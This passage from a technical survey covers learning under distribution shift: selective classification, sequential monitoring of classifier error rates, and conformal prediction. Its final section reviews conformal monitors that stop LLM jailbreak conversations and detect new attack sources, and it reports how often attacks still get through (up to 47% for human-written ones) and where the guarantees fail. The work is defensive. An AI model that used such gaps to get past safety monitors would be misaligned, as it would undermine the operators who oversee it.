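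Rejectron can also be computationally hard to run, because step 2 requires finding the classifier with the fewest errors on noisy labels, which is NP-hard for many simple classes. Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift*, show that a weaker learner is enough, one that tolerates noise in only one of the two labels. They also prove the converse, that any algorithm with guarantees on errors under Q and rejections under P could be used to build such a learner.

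Their algorithm first splits the inputs by h's answer and then looks for target inputs that stand out within each part. Without the split, it could miss some of them. Suppose P produces two opposite points on a circle, Q also produces another opposite pair, and C contains only straight lines through the centre. No such line separates the old pair from the new pair. But splitting by h's answer leaves one old point and one new point in each part, and a line in C can separate those.

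### Testing the shift first

*Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (2023) has the learner test the whole batch and accept or refuse it, rather than abstain on individual inputs. The learner may refuse only if it detects a shift. If it accepts, its classifier must have a low error rate on Q, up to a term that depends on λ, the lowest combined error rate on P and Q that any classifier in C achieves.

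In the interval example with only 0s, the learner could accept the batch if no gap contained more than 100 test numbers. The distribution might still have changed, but harmlessly, because every interval that fits the labels would give nearly the same answers on the batch. If an adversary put 200 of the 10,000 test numbers in one gap, this learner would refuse all 10,000, whereas the selective classifier would refuse only the numbers in that gap. Refusing the whole batch makes sense when someone is deciding whether to deploy a classifier at a new site, but it would let a few attackers shut down a public service.

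As in Ben-David and colleagues' bound, λ depends on the target labels, so the developer still has to assume that it is small.

### Tracking errors with labels

An operator can monitor a deployed classifier for signs that its error rate has risen, but without labels those signs are only indirect. Leong's monitor for safety classifiers detected 86.8% of constructed shifts after an average of 40 requests, but it responds to changes in the scores rather than to a loss of accuracy.

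With labels, the operator can track the error rate itself. Podkopaev and Ramdas did this in 2022 with sequential tests, which remain valid however often the operator checks them. For example, an operator who wants an alarm if the filter's error rate rises above 2% can use a betting test. The test starts with an imaginary $1, multiplies it by 1.85 whenever a labelled request turns out to be a mistake, and multiplies it by 0.983 otherwise. It raises an alarm if the money reaches $20. At an error rate of 2%, the money stays the same on average, so by Ville's inequality the chance that it ever reaches $20 is at most 5%.

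This guarantee covers false alarms but not the speed of detection. At an error rate of 3.7%, the alarm needs about 500 labels on average to go off. If staff label a random 1% of requests, the filter will have made about 1,850 mistakes by then. If the filter gets every request wrong, five labels are enough to set off the alarm.

A rise in the error rate takes longer to detect if it follows a long period without one. After 2,000 labels at the original error rate of 1.45%, the betting test's wealth has typically fallen almost to zero, and detecting a rise to 3.7% then takes about 3,300 labels. Restarting the test at intervals avoids this, but each restart adds another chance of a false alarm.

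Weighted conformal martingales, which Prinster and colleagues introduced in 2025, combine this kind of monitoring with adaptation. They use betting to test whether conformal scores still rank as expected after weighting for covariate shift. The method can therefore adapt to a change in the inputs and raise an alarm only for changes that the weights do not explain.

### Adjusting the threshold as labels arrive

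Gibbs and Candès's adaptive conformal inference (2021) corrects the prediction sets after every label instead of waiting for an alarm. It keeps a working miss rate, αₜ, and uses it to set the threshold. If the latest set missed the correct label, the method lowers αₜ by γ(1 − α), which enlarges the next set. If the set contained the label, it raises αₜ by γα. When αₜ falls to zero or below, the set contains every label and cannot miss, so αₜ always stays between −γ and 1 + γ. Adding up all the changes then gives

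$$\Big|\text{miss rate over }T\text{ rounds}-\alpha\Big|\ \le\ \frac{\max(\alpha_1,1-\alpha_1)+\gamma}{\gamma T}.$$

This holds for every sequence, including one that an adversary chooses in response to each set. With α = α₁ = 10% and γ = 0.005, the miss rate is within one percentage point of the target after about 18,100 rounds.

The guarantee is an average over time, so it permits bursts of errors. If αₜ starts at 10%, an adversary can cause up to 23 misses in a row before the prediction sets contain every label. If a run of easy requests has first pushed αₜ to its maximum, the burst can exceed 200 misses. The method also needs the correct label after every prediction, which few operators have.

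*Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (Skalse, Pona and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that needs far fewer labels. In each round, the method either outputs a prediction set or has a person label the input, choosing between the two at random. It gets no feedback on whether the sets it outputs were right. Each label shows how every candidate threshold would have performed, and the method gradually shifts towards the best ones.

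A threshold's reward is 0 when its set misses the correct label and between β and 1 when the set contains it, with higher rewards for stricter thresholds. The loosest threshold includes every label, so its reward is always β. The method's average reward therefore falls short of β by at most its average regret against the best fixed threshold. Coverage is at least as high as the average reward. With 100 candidate thresholds, Skalse and colleagues' regret bound implies expected coverage of at least β minus 5.3 percentage points over a million rounds, and the method requires about 10,000 labels. Over 1,000 rounds, the possible shortfall grows to 53 points, so the guarantee is useful only for long deployments. It also assumes that the adversary chose the whole sequence in advance, whereas real attackers can respond to what they see.

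### Auditing an old model on new labels

If the target distribution has changed but is stable again, a small batch of fresh labels is enough for ordinary conformal prediction. In *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift*, Zhou, Fathony and colleagues (2026) use part of such a batch to train an audit model, which predicts whether the old model is right on a given input, and the rest to calibrate the prediction sets. These sets have marginal coverage of at least 1 − α, however the new data differ from the old.

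A second version aims for the same coverage on inputs where the old model is reliable and on inputs where it isn't. Its success depends on how accurately the audit model separates the two groups. If the old model is unreliable on 10% of inputs and the audit model puts 2% of all inputs in the wrong group, the theorem allows coverage on the unreliable group to fall 22 percentage points below a 90% target.

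Zhou and colleagues tested the methods on tumour images, with 90% of the target data from the original hospital and 10% from another. With 200 to 2,000 new labels, every method, including standard conformal prediction, reached 90% coverage overall. But the standard method covered too few of the images on which the old model was unreliable, and the audited versions did better. The paper's motivating example is fraud detection, where tactics keep changing. The guarantee holds for later cases only while they remain exchangeable with the labelled ones, so each new tactic may require another batch of labels.

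### Detecting harmful requests

Two papers from late 2026 apply conformal methods to jailbreaks. In *Conf-Guard*, Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem (2026) stop a conversation when a safety score falls below a threshold. They calibrate the threshold on malicious conversations so that, with probability at least γ, a new attack is stopped before any harmful response appears. The usual ranking argument proves this guarantee if the new attack is exchangeable with the calibration attacks, as when attackers are drawn at random from a fixed pool. With fewer than 99 calibration attacks, the threshold for γ = 99% stops every conversation at the start.

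They found no violations across 78 combinations of dataset, setting and underlying classifier. But blocking most attacks can mean stopping many harmless conversations. When they allowed only 5% of harmless conversations to be stopped, between 3% and 13% of attacks succeeded on four datasets with automated attackers. On two datasets built from human-written attacks, 20% and 47% succeeded.

Another test calibrated the threshold on ten attack strategies and evaluated it on three others. Coverage met the target in most cases, but one failure occurred when Llama Prompt Guard 2 supplied the scores. This suggests that the scores carry over to some new strategies, but the theorem does not guarantee that coverage will meet the target on new strategies.

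Qian, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources*, try to detect when attacks start coming from a new source. For each prompt and each known source, their method computes a conformal p-value, roughly the share of that source's calibration prompts that are at least as unusual as the new prompt. It then averages the evidence against each source over the last ten prompts. It raises an alarm only when the average for every known source stays above a threshold for three steps in a row, so each decision depends on twelve prompts.

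The theory assumes that prompts are independent draws from one source until the attacker switches to another, and that the new source differs clearly from every known one. Even then, the guarantee can require windows much longer than ten prompts. With ten known sources, 100 calibration prompts for each and an average margin of 1 above the threshold, guaranteeing detection with 95% probability takes a window of about 70 prompts.

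Qian and colleagues held out each of eleven attack methods in turn. The ten-prompt method detected 45.8% of switches to an unseen method within 500 prompts, and a version that accumulates evidence over the whole stream detected 64.8%. Neither raised an alarm on any of 1,835 streams from a single known source. The attacks they missed mostly resembled a known method, and the correlation between the size of the margin and the detection rate was 0.98.

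They also replayed recorded attacks to see what the monitors would add to two existing defences. One defence had blocked 39.7% of the attacks that originally succeeded, and the monitors raised this to 47.1% and 49.7%. For the other, the share rose from 30.4% to 37.4% and 40.0%. In calculating these increases, they assumed that every prompt sent for stricter review after an alarm would have been stopped.
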